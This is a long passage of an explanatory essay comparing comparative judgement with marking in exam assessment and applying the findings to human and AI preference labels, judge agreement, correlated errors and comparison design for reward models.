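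Gill divided the exercises into 20 data sets, and decisions based on marks had the higher correlation in 16 of them. The average correlation was 0.48 for marks and 0.44 for judges. Several data sets came from the same exercise, but marks still did better in eight of ten exercises when each was counted once. They did better even though the two scripts in a pair usually had different markers, who may not have been equally strict.

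In four exercises, each script appeared in enough comparisons to get a Bradley–Terry score. These scores predicted the other papers slightly better than marks in sociology (0.67 against 0.66) and worse in three sets of English scripts (0.77 against 0.84, 0.68 against 0.81 and 0.71 against 0.77). Gill warns against reading much into this, since there were few scripts and a pooled score isn't directly comparable with a detailed mark.

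Gill also offers two explanations for the main result. Judges may make worse decisions when they compare quickly, or they may reward different skills that marks on other papers don't capture. If the second explanation is right, the test may have favoured marks because it used them as its standard. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test whether comparisons on one paper predict comparisons on another better than marks do.

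A later study, *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), provides part of that test. It used pairwise scores for one essay to predict marks for a second essay by the same student. In follow-up work, examiners also scored the second essay by pairwise comparison, and the prediction was no better. If comparisons captured a skill that marks miss, the correlation should have risen. This result makes the second explanation less likely, though it covers only one kind of English essay.

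For the exercises with packs of four, Gill split each ranking into six pairs and analysed the pairs as separate decisions, so the 600 pairs from one geography paper came from only 100 rankings.

### Ranked packs and a single ranking of sixty answers

Exam researchers had used ranked packs since at least 2005, when Bramley's *A rank-ordering method for equating tests by expert judgement* adapted Thurstone's paired comparisons to compare the difficulty of two exams. Judges ranked packs of scripts with the marks removed from best to worst. Bramley then converted the rankings into pairs, as *Comparing the simplified pairs method* notes, and fitted a pairwise model.

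Bramley recognised that these pairs were not independent. According to Holmes, Black and Morin, in *Marking reliability studies 2017*, he thought this made little difference except that it inflated the reliability. The calculations for rank breaking support this and suggest that the inflation can be large. In a pack of ten evenly matched scripts, the true error variance is 11/3 times what the independent-pairs formula gives. A reported reliability of 0.95 would then correspond to a true reliability of about 0.82.

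Holmes and colleagues, who worked for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, avoided the problem by comparing complete rankings. For each of three questions from AS-level history papers, 12 to 15 examiners ranked all 60 answers. To make this manageable, the principal examiner for each question chose six or seven "anchor" answers to mark out the scale. Examiners placed each new answer between two anchors and then refined its position. They worked from a chart of what makes a good answer instead of the mark scheme.

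Ranking was about as reliable as marking. Examiners' rankings correlated on average at 0.59 with the principal examiner's order, compared with 0.57 for marks from a parallel study, and the difference was not statistically significant. Correlations between pairs of examiners averaged 0.52 for rankings and 0.53 for marks. Most of the people ranking had never marked that exam paper, so experienced examiners might have done somewhat better. The two tasks took about the same time.

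The same examiners also made 60 random pairwise choices each. Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload* quotes Ofqual's finding that pairwise choices could match the predictive accuracy of double marking in significantly less time. Wheadon calculates that they matched single marking after four judgements per script and double marking after five (*Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking!*, 2018). Benton and Gallacher needed about 13 comparisons per essay to match double marking.

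Familiarity may explain some of this gap. Each history examiner saw each answer about twice during the comparisons, and half the examiners had already ranked the same answers, so they could rely partly on memory. The judges in Benton and Gallacher's data saw each essay only once. The history examiners had also spent a day learning a shared view of what makes a good answer.

### Pairs, packs of ten and quick marks

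Walland and Benton compared how long examiners took to judge pairs, rank packs and do what they call levels-only marking, which also uses several judges. In levels-only marking, a marker gives each essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within each level. Fifteen GCSE English examiners worked on a different set of 150 essays for each method, so that nobody would speed up by recognising an essay. The three sets had the same distribution of original marks.

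Each essay appeared in up to 20 pairs or eight packs of ten, or received five levels-only marks. Walland and Benton dropped one inconsistent judge from the pairs and packs. They fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the complete rankings, so they didn't count the 45 pairs in each pack as independent evidence. The last column of the table below gives the correlation with the student's marks for a similar essay.

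| Method | Judgements per essay | Judge hours per 1,000 essays | Estimated reliability | Correlation with second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 12 | 365 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Pairs | 18.7 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
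| Packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Three quick, levels-only marks per essay took about as long as one full mark and predicted the second essay significantly better. Pairwise comparisons eventually predicted it about as well, but they took 304 hours to reach the same correlation of 0.71, nearly twice as long as the quick marks. This supports Benton and Gallacher's view, because levels-only marking combines several judges' marks without asking anyone to compare essays.

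The results for packs are harder to interpret. A pack of ten took 30.6 minutes, as long as 8.4 pairs at 3.65 minutes each. Under Plackett–Luce, ranking ten evenly matched essays gives as much information as 14.1 independent pairs, so packs should give about 1.7 times as much information per minute. Per essay read, the ratio would be 2.8. The estimated reliability favours packs more strongly than the per-minute calculation does, because three packs per essay reached 0.80 in less than half the time that pairs needed to reach 0.79.

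However, the packs' scores predicted the second essay less well than this reliability would suggest. Even after 7.5 packs per essay, the correlation was only 0.64, against 0.74 for pairs. The essays used for packs were somewhat harder to predict from, with a correlation of 0.60 for the original marks against 0.64 in the pairs set. The remaining difference could be chance, since the gap between packs and pairs was not statistically significant. Or judges ranking packs may have made more mistakes that the reliability formula misses, such as relying on the same shortcuts when tired.

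Interviews with the examiners suggest why ranking ten essays might cause such mistakes (Walland, 2022, *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*). One examiner described losing track from about the seventh essay onwards. Seven of the fifteen found pairs less mentally demanding than packs, and three found the opposite. Some examiners gave each essay a mark before putting the pack in order, and a ranking made this way can't contain more information than the marks behind it.

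### Linking two exams with simplified pairs

An exam board may want to know whether this year's paper was harder than last year's, to set fair grade boundaries. Because every script already has a mark, the board only needs to know how marks on one paper translate into marks on the other, not a new score for each script.

*Simplified pairs* takes advantage of this by using most scripts in only one comparison. Judges see one script from each year, without the marks, and choose the better one. A logistic regression then relates their choices to the two marks. If judges are equally likely to choose a script with 60 marks this year or one with 62 last year, this year's paper was two marks harder. Examiners can learn very little about either script from a single comparison, but they can estimate the difference between the papers from several hundred.

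In Research Matters' *Comparative Judgement in educational assessment* (2022), Benton and colleagues summarise 20 studies by the exam board OCR. Thirteen were pilots, and the other seven helped set real grade boundaries in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had removed the usual statistical evidence. The table compares the designs. The standard errors come from the pilots and are percentages of the maximum mark, while the average hours cover all 20 studies. The last column adjusts the hours to a common standard error of 2%, assuming precision grows in proportion to time.

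| Design | Standard error of the difference in difficulty | Average judge hours | Hours for a standard error of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, each script used many times | 1.90 | 100 | 90 |
| Packs, each script used several times | 1.70 | 46.5 | 34 |
| Simplified pairs | 1.53 | 32.5 | 19 |
| Simplified packs | 1.92 | 21.4 | 20 |

Using each script once saved far more time than switching from pairs to packs. Comparing a script repeatedly mainly makes its own score more precise, which the exam board doesn't need, while new scripts add evidence about the two exam papers. The designs varied in subject and length, and only one study used packs with repeated scripts, so the hours are only a rough guide.

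The figures for packs may also be too optimistic. If a pack contains two evenly matched scripts from each year, and the regression treats its four comparisons between years as independent, the standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.29. Correcting it would raise the time required for simplified packs from 20 hours to about 33, even if every pack held only four scripts.

Judges took five to six minutes per decision, counting a pack of four as three decisions and a pack of eight as seven. When the scripts are evenly matched, a ranking of four gives as much evidence as 3.8 independent pairs, so it gives only about 1.3 times as much evidence per minute as separate pairs. For a pack of eight, the ratio is 1.5.

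The grade boundaries from these comparisons were at least plausible. Of the 36 boundaries in the pilots, 30 fell within the confidence interval from the comparisons, and the other six were no more than two marks outside it. But the exam board had set the actual boundaries mostly by imperfect statistical methods, so agreement with them doesn't prove the comparisons were right.

Training a reward model is more like this task than like scoring essays, because it also doesn't require a precise score for each answer. The exam-board results therefore support spending judges' time on new answers. They don't show how many judgements a reward model needs, because it has far more weights to estimate than a regression on two marks.

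### What defenders of comparative judgement reply

Defenders argue that a mark scheme can distort what examiners reward. Holmes and colleagues describe marks bunching just below a level because many answers lack one required feature, and teachers narrowing their lessons to what earns marks. Comparing whole essays lets judges reward qualities that a scheme describes badly. Several examiners in Walland's study mentioned flair, originality and imagination, and some enjoyed not having to choose between phrases such as "deliberately adapted" and "confidently adapted".

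Holistic judgement can also reward the wrong things. Two of Walland's examiners said that handwriting had influenced them. The editorial in Research Matters reports experiments in which judges treated a blank answer as worse than a wrong one. It also reports that judges were observed adding up marks despite being told not to. Students and teachers also learn less about the reasons for a score when it comes from many unexplained choices.

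Another argument for pairwise choices is that comparisons of the time each method takes leave out the work of writing a mark scheme, training people to use it and checking that they do. Walland and Benton note that other researchers consider pairwise choices more practical for teachers assessing work in their own schools, where complicated schemes take too long to learn. Benton and Gallacher also accept that it may be feasible to collect so many judgements because comparing is simple.

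Nearly all the evidence against a special benefit from comparing comes from exams with established mark schemes and experienced markers. Gill cites an earlier study (Gill and Bramley, 2013) in which examiners made absolute judgements without a mark scheme, and relative judgements were more accurate. Similarly, comparison helped the judges of paintings most where the criteria were vague. A developer who can write down what a good answer must contain may therefore do well with several quick ratings.

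## How reliable preference labels are beside essay judgements

In comparative judgement, each essay appears in a dozen or more comparisons, while a typical pair of AI answers gets one label. With so little data, developers can't calculate how reliable each answer's score is. They usually report agreement instead, meaning how often two judges prefer the same answer.

### Agreement in preference datasets

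People in OpenAI's early projects agreed with each other about 73% of the time. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who labelled none of that data agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where people compared summaries, even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, though this rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

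Newer human data are scarce. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that as of 2026 no open model comes with all its human preference data and the methods behind them. The largest recent public collections are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. For the latest, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered labels on more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science and programming. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed the unfiltered labels of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref in *Diverging Preferences*. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare long research reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided the label.

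For the HelpSteer and MultiPref labels, the researchers report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. With two equally common options, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement would give a kappa of (73 − 50)/50, or 0.46. The table's figures are weighted kappas, which also account for how far apart two judges are on a scale of preference strength, so they can't be converted into percentage agreement.

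| Data | Judges per pair | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | 0.27 | – |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from ratings | 3 to 5 | 0.39 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | – | 0.89 |

The two highest figures cover only the labels left after filtering. The HelpSteer3-Preference developers used the same filtering method as for HelpSteer2-Preference. In that earlier dataset, Wang and colleagues found that keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs on which annotators disagreed widely raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.84.

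Filtering of this kind can produce high agreement even when judges choose at random. If three judges toss coins and the developer keeps only the unanimous pairs, a quarter of the pairs remain, all with perfect agreement. Filtering may still improve the training data when judges can see real differences, but it also removes close pairs, which a reward model will often have to score. Lv and colleagues instead kept two strong reports for each question, because a model learns less about fine distinctions from pairs with an obvious winner.

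*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, reports around 80% agreement on legal questions, based on a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. Because the check covered only about 67 pairs, the standard error is roughly five percentage points.

### What 73% agreement means

Suppose all pairs are equally hard, and each judge independently gives the majority answer with probability p. Two judges agree when both give it or neither does:

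agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two judges agree 73% of the time, each gives the majority answer 84% of the time (p = 0.84). They agree less often than that because either judge can depart from the majority answer.

Some pairs are harder than others, though. At the other extreme, judges might be certain about 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time, but each would match a fixed answer key only 73% of the time. Any other mixture gives a figure between 73% and 84%. A reward model that always picked the answer most judges prefer would also score between 73% and 84% when tested on single labels from these judges, so a test accuracy of 80% may be close to the maximum.

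Agreement can't be compared directly with scale separation reliability (SSR), because agreement is measured on single choices and SSR on scores pooled from many. But we can calculate how often two essay judges would agree on the same pair. If each judge picks the first essay with probability p, they agree with probability 1 − 2p(1−p), which we average over random pairs of essays. If the essays' true scores have a variance of 3, the average is 73%, the same as for InstructGPT's labellers. These essays reach a reliability of 0.80 after about 12 comparisons each and 0.90 after about 26.

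Judges can agree even less on real essays. The 135 argumentative texts with a true variance of 1.59 had an SSR of 0.81, but under the fitted model two judges would agree on only about 68% of random pairs. A single preference label is therefore about as reliable as a single decision between two essays. The essay scores are more reliable because each one combines many decisions.

### Pooling labels within a pair and across prompts

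A developer can ask several judges about the same pair and take the majority vote. If all pairs are equally hard and each judge gives the majority answer 84% of the time, a vote of three gives it 93% of the time and a vote of five 97%. If judges are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, voting doesn't help, because the majority vote on the uncertain pairs is still random.

Real data probably fall between these cases. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one person's label agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label from three people agreed 77% of the time. If all comparisons were equally difficult, we would expect a rise to about 79%, but the sampling error is too large to rule out equal difficulty.

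When each pair has only one label, the reward model has to combine labels from different prompts. Suppose 1,000 pairs on different subjects each contain one answer that explains its reasoning and one that doesn't, and judges choose the explained answer 84% of the time. The model can then estimate the average value of an explanation at 1.65, with a standard error of about 0.09. This works even if individual labels are wrong, as long as the errors are independent.

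This pooling works only for features that the prompts share. If a judge misses the false claim that the Moon slows the Earth by a day every four years, no other label on that pair corrects the mistake. Labels on other prompts help only if the model learns from them to recognise false claims in general.

### Many labels from one judge

Judges also make correlated errors. A judge who favours long answers will do so in every batch, and the model may learn that preference as if many people shared it. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the features known to sway judges.

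The *design effect* measures how much this dependence inflates the variance of an average. If each judge gives m labels, and the errors in any two of a judge's labels have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent labels. The factor of (K + 1)/3 for split rankings is the design effect for K − 1 comparisons per answer and a correlation of 1/3.

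Even a small correlation between labels from the same judge matters when each judge gives many labels. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer the longer of two equally good answers. Half the judges choose the longer answer 57% of the time, and the other half choose it 43% of the time. This makes the correlation, ρ, about 0.02. If 20 judges give 500 labels each, the design effect is about 11, so the 10,000 labels give about as much information as 900 independent ones. Doubling the number of labels from each judge would raise that to about 950, while doubling the number of judges would raise it to about 1,800.

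With this correlation, one judge's labels can't be worth more than 1/ρ, or 50, independent labels. The 16 experts who compared research reports gave roughly 1,000 labels each, but on a question like this one their labels together would be worth at most 800 independent ones. HelpSteer3-Preference averages about 20 to 30 labels per annotator, which would give a design effect of only about 1.5. These figures are illustrations, because the true correlation depends on the judges and the feature. It may be much lower for factual errors than for length.

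Adding judges reduces the effect of individual habits but not of habits that all judges share. If every judge favours long answers, a larger panel only measures that preference more precisely.

### Random errors and real differences

Two judges may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose judges choose the shorter of two answers 70% of the time. Each judge might pick it 70% of the time, or 70% of judges might always pick the shorter answer while the other 30% always pick the longer one. In both cases, two different judges agree 58% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model scores the shorter answer 0.85 higher. The developer can only tell the cases apart by asking the same judges again, who would repeat their own choice 58% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

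*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people chose between AI answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The changes included switches to "about the same" as well as reversals. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a good part of the disagreement between judges could come from each person's own inconsistency.

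Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to taste. Judges clearly diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why, allowing more than one reason per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and mistakes in an answer in 14% and 24%. This shows that people had sensible grounds for preferring either answer, but not that the judges would make the same choices again.

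Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect no preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, one person saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in another 14. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common the problem is. Among 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of pairs.

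In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, removing inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, and the more consistent judges rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But a judge who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether it improves a reward model is an open question.

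### What a single score does with different values

A single score represents a split between groups as a weak preference that everyone shares. In the example with short and long answers, best-of-N sampling would pick the short answer every time, including for the 30% who always prefer the long one.

A reward model's scores can also suggest more certainty than the judges had. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points when judges agreed, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when they disagreed with strong preferences on both sides.

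Sometimes several answers are acceptable, and naming one winner hides this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example that people may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers.

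That figure is weaker evidence of differing values than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved answers. The study does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice can't record.

Reward models can instead predict a spread as well as an average. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every judge's label, rather than the majority label, to output a distribution of scores for each answer. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also studies models that predict a mean and a standard deviation and are trained on the share of judges who chose each answer.

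Developers can't determine the spread of judges' opinions from the share of votes alone. An even split might mean that everyone finds the answers equally good or that two camps strongly disagree. In Thurstone's formula, equal means give a 50% win rate whatever the standard deviations are. Developers need further evidence, such as how strongly each judge felt or how the same judge voted on other pairs.

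A reward model can also take account of who is asking. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes one that is given facts about the user and compares answers on 12 features, such as whether they make unwarranted personal assumptions. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge given the same facts. The test used only pairs with a strong preference, for which people repeated their own choices 74% of the time. By the earlier formula, the best possible accuracy on such labels could be as high as 85%, so the model may still have room to improve.

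### How consistent AI judges are

AI judges can label far more pairs than people can, and developers can easily test them for consistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time, and each model saw every pair in both orders. The answers in an easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in a hard set all came from one model. The table shows how often the judges changed their verdict when the order was reversed.

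| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The hard pairs resemble those a reward model scores in best-of-N sampling, where all the answers come from the same model. The comparison between people and AI models is unfair to people. Each AI model judged both orders, but different people judged the two orders, so the human figure also includes disagreement between individuals.

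Newer models still show order effects. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas on significance and clarity, and its verdicts were consistent in only 72% to 76% of cases. People may show a slight order effect too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

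Feng and colleagues also tested whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking, with ties allowed. To fit one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to change an average of at least 4.1 of its 30 verdicts on each hard question. Most of these changes come from order effects. When the order was swapped, the model contradicted itself on 25% of the 15 pairs, or about 3.8 pairs per question, and each of those needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.3 changes per question for cycles, though some cycles may be hidden among the contradictory pairs.

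Order inconsistency seems to arise partly because models apply different criteria to different pairs. When a model wrote its criteria once for each question and used them for every pair, order inconsistency fell by 16%. Another remedy is to show the model each pair in both orders and count contradictory choices as a tie, but this takes twice as many judgements.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

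Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small, older models score each of 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92%. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human rating, even though the nine human raters agreed almost perfectly. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) also found that an AI model's judgements of which parts of a scientific paper contributed most were more repeatable than people's, but warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time.

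High consistency shows that a judge makes few random errors, but not that it measures quality. Consistency is still useful to check, because a judge who contradicts itself half the time can't be measuring quality well. But a program that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and if it judged essays, its SSR and split-half reliability would both be close to 1. A fair trial of an AI model as an essay judge would have to compare its scores with those of a separate human panel or with the students' other results.

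Repeated calls to the same model add little information. In the design-effect formula, ρ is close to 1 for systematic errors, so ten labels from one model give barely more information than one. Using different models should help if they make different mistakes.

### Errors that AI judges share

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives a design effect of 1 + 8 × 0.39, or about 4.1, so the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. For choices between AI answers, the nine models were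 equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied preference pairs using a main panel of five small open models, each with two prompts. These ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Treating all their votes as independent can make a small difference look significant. In one part of the test, comparisons based on 100 pairs were significant 79% of the time when the researchers counted every vote separately, but only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

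Stronger models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on an average of 92% of pairs from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were only as informative as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

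Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for part of this correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each model made independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, the models would appear 92% accurate and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping some labels at random hardly changed the result for the small models, but those models made so many errors that a few bad labels mattered little. The cause is even harder to identify on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, where the same three models matched only 71% of the labels, with an error correlation of 0.60. The models may share a blind spot or a view of safety that differs from the annotators'.

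Agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is right. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 82% of pairs, two people on 44%, and a person and a model on about 64%. Many of the human disagreements involved ties, and two people chose opposite winners in only 10% of cases. Neither model was much closer to the human verdicts than the other.

Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors less correlated but doesn't necessarily improve the labels. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench 2 pairs, slightly less often than the three strong models alone. They recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted labels, which can show how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share.

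## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

After finding suitable judges, a developer still has to decide how many answers to show them at a time and which to show together. Generating answers is much cheaper than having them judged, so the developer can usually generate far more than the judges will read and choose which ones to show.

### How long a list to rank

Judges with time to read 1,800 answers could read them as separate pairs, lists of four or lists of nine. The table uses the information in a ranking of evenly matched answers under the Plackett–Luce model.

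| Task | Prompts covered | Pairs implied | Effective pairs | Gain over separate pairs | Rise in noise that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 900 | 900 | 900 | – | – |
| Lists of four | 450 | 2,700 | 1,725 | 1.92 times | 1.38 times |
| Lists of nine | 200 | 7,200 | 2,468 | 2.74 times | 1.66 times |

The gains assume that judges perceive each answer as accurately in a long list as in a pair. For close answers, information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation, so the gain from lists of four disappears if ranking multiplies that standard deviation by √1.92, or about 1.38. For lists of nine, the gain disappears at a factor of 1.66.

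These limits can also be expressed as accuracy. Suppose a judge orders two answers correctly 88% of the time when they appear as a pair. If the judge's accuracy on those two answers falls to 81% in a list of four, or 77% in a list of nine, ranking gives no more evidence per answer read than separate pairs do. A developer can check for such a drop by giving judges some of the same answers in both formats.

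Judges also spend time deciding. Sorting K answers takes at least log2(K!) yes-or-no comparisons on average, which is 4.6 for four answers and 18.5 for nine. The next table includes both reading and deciding time, and shows how much evidence ranking gives per minute as a multiple of what separate pairs give.

| Time for one decision | Lists of four | Lists of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1.92 | 2.74 |
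| Half the time it takes to read an answer | 1.52 | 1.69 |
| The same as reading an answer | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Twice as long as reading an answer | 1.16 | 1.07 |

Lists therefore suit long answers that are easy to tell apart once read. The exam-board timings imply a gain of about 1.3 for packs of four, but a fall in accuracy from 88% to 85% would cancel it.

There are few direct measurements of how accuracy changes with list length. Shah and colleagues cite psychological research on the limits of human memory, including Saaty and Ozdemir's recommendation to compare no more than seven options. Shah and colleagues also extend their theory to judges who pick the best of m items. As the number of judgements grows, the error shrinks at the same rate for any fixed m, so m changes the error only by a constant factor. They expect noise to grow with m, but their bounds are too loose to identify the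 best list length.

Some evidence comes from *best–worst scaling*, in which a judge names only the best and the worst item on a list. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, describes this as less demanding than ranking every item. *Taboo language across the globe*, which used the method to measure how offensive words are, cites research by Hollis that found lists of six items best balanced data quality and efficiency. Judging words takes far less reading than judging AI answers, so the best length may differ for lists of AI answers.

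The same study counts ten pairwise results from each list of six, five for the best item and five for the worst. This counts best against worst twice, and the nine distinct results are not independent. Under Plackett–Luce, naming the best and worst of six evenly matched items carries as much information as 5.8 independent pairs, or 81% of the information in a full ranking. The share is 93% for four items and 69% for nine. Splitting these judgements into pairs can bias the scores, so a developer should fit them with a model of the whole choice.

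*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* reports that the method can score 50 items in 50 trials, whereas comparing every pair would take 1,225. But 500 comparisons would be enough under the common guideline of ten per item, and each pair takes less reading than the longer list in a best-worst trial.

### List length against prompt variety

Longer lists also cover fewer prompts, which matters when the same feature is worth more on some prompts than on others. Judges may value a worked example highly in an answer about algebra and not at all in a poem. Let τ be the standard deviation of the feature's value across prompts. If the developer collects E effective pairs on each of P prompts, the variance of the estimated average value is roughly

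variance = (τ² + 4/E) / P

The 4 is the variance from one choice between evenly matched answers that differ by one unit of the feature. More judgements on the same prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. The budget of 1,800 readings gives these standard errors.

| Variation across prompts (τ) | Separate pairs | Lists of four | Lists of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
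| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.113 |

Lists of nine are best when τ is below 0.5, lists of four when it is between 0.5 and 1.4, and separate pairs when it is higher. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, so a τ of 1 is a substantial difference between prompts, though a plausible one for a general-purpose assistant. Lists of four are never far from the best choice in this table, so they are a sensible starting point if judges can rank four answers without making many more mistakes than they make with pairs. For a narrow task such as summarising news articles, longer lists may be better.

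### Which pairs carry the most information

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice between two answers carries Fisher information p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 when the answers are evenly matched and 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time, so it takes nearly three choices of the second kind to match one of the first. This suggests asking about pairs that are close to evenly matched, which is how adaptive comparative judgement chooses pairs of essays.

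A reward model's purpose is different, because it has to learn the weights of features that many answers share. Liu, Shi and Sun give the information from one comparison in a model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Adding it up over all the comparisons gives the information matrix

M = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where x is the list of feature differences between the two answers, and x xᵀ is the table of products of every two entries in that list. The inverse of M gives the variances of the estimated weights and the covariances between them. A comparison adds a lot of information if its result is hard to predict and the answers differ in features about which the developer knows little.

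The developer needs a single number to compare two such matrices. *D-optimal design* uses the determinant, and chooses the comparisons that make

log det M

as large as possible. If M contains information about two features and no overlap between them, the determinant is the product of the two amounts. More generally, the volume of the region that probably contains the true weights is proportional to 1/√(det M), so D-optimal design shrinks that region as much as possible. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

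1 + p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x

The term xᵀM⁻¹x is the variance of the predicted gap between the two answers. A program can therefore build a D-optimal set by repeatedly adding the comparison with the largest product of p(1 − p) and this variance. Each addition changes M and lowers the variance for similar comparisons, so the program is less likely to pick them next.

Suppose a reward model has two features, an answer's length and how well it gives reasons. The existing comparisons give 20 units of information about the weight on length and 2 about the weight on reasons. The current estimates of these weights are 0 and 1.

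| How the two answers differ | Chance that the better one wins | p(1 − p) | Increase in the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units in each feature | 52% | 0.249 | 0.1% |
| 2 units in length | 50% | 0.250 | 5% |
| 1 unit in reasons | 73% | 0.197 | 10% |
| 2 units in reasons | 88% | 0.105 | 21% |
| 4 units in reasons | 98% | 0.018 | 14% |

The two comparisons closest to a tie are the least useful, because the first is between near-duplicates and the second concerns a weight the developer already knows well. The most useful comparison would be between answers that differ by 2.4 units in reasons, where the better one wins 92% of the time. A near tie is the most informative only among comparisons with the same feature differences. When the features are fixed but the developer can choose how far apart the answers are, a fairly one-sided comparison can be more informative.

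### How the pattern of comparisons affects the error

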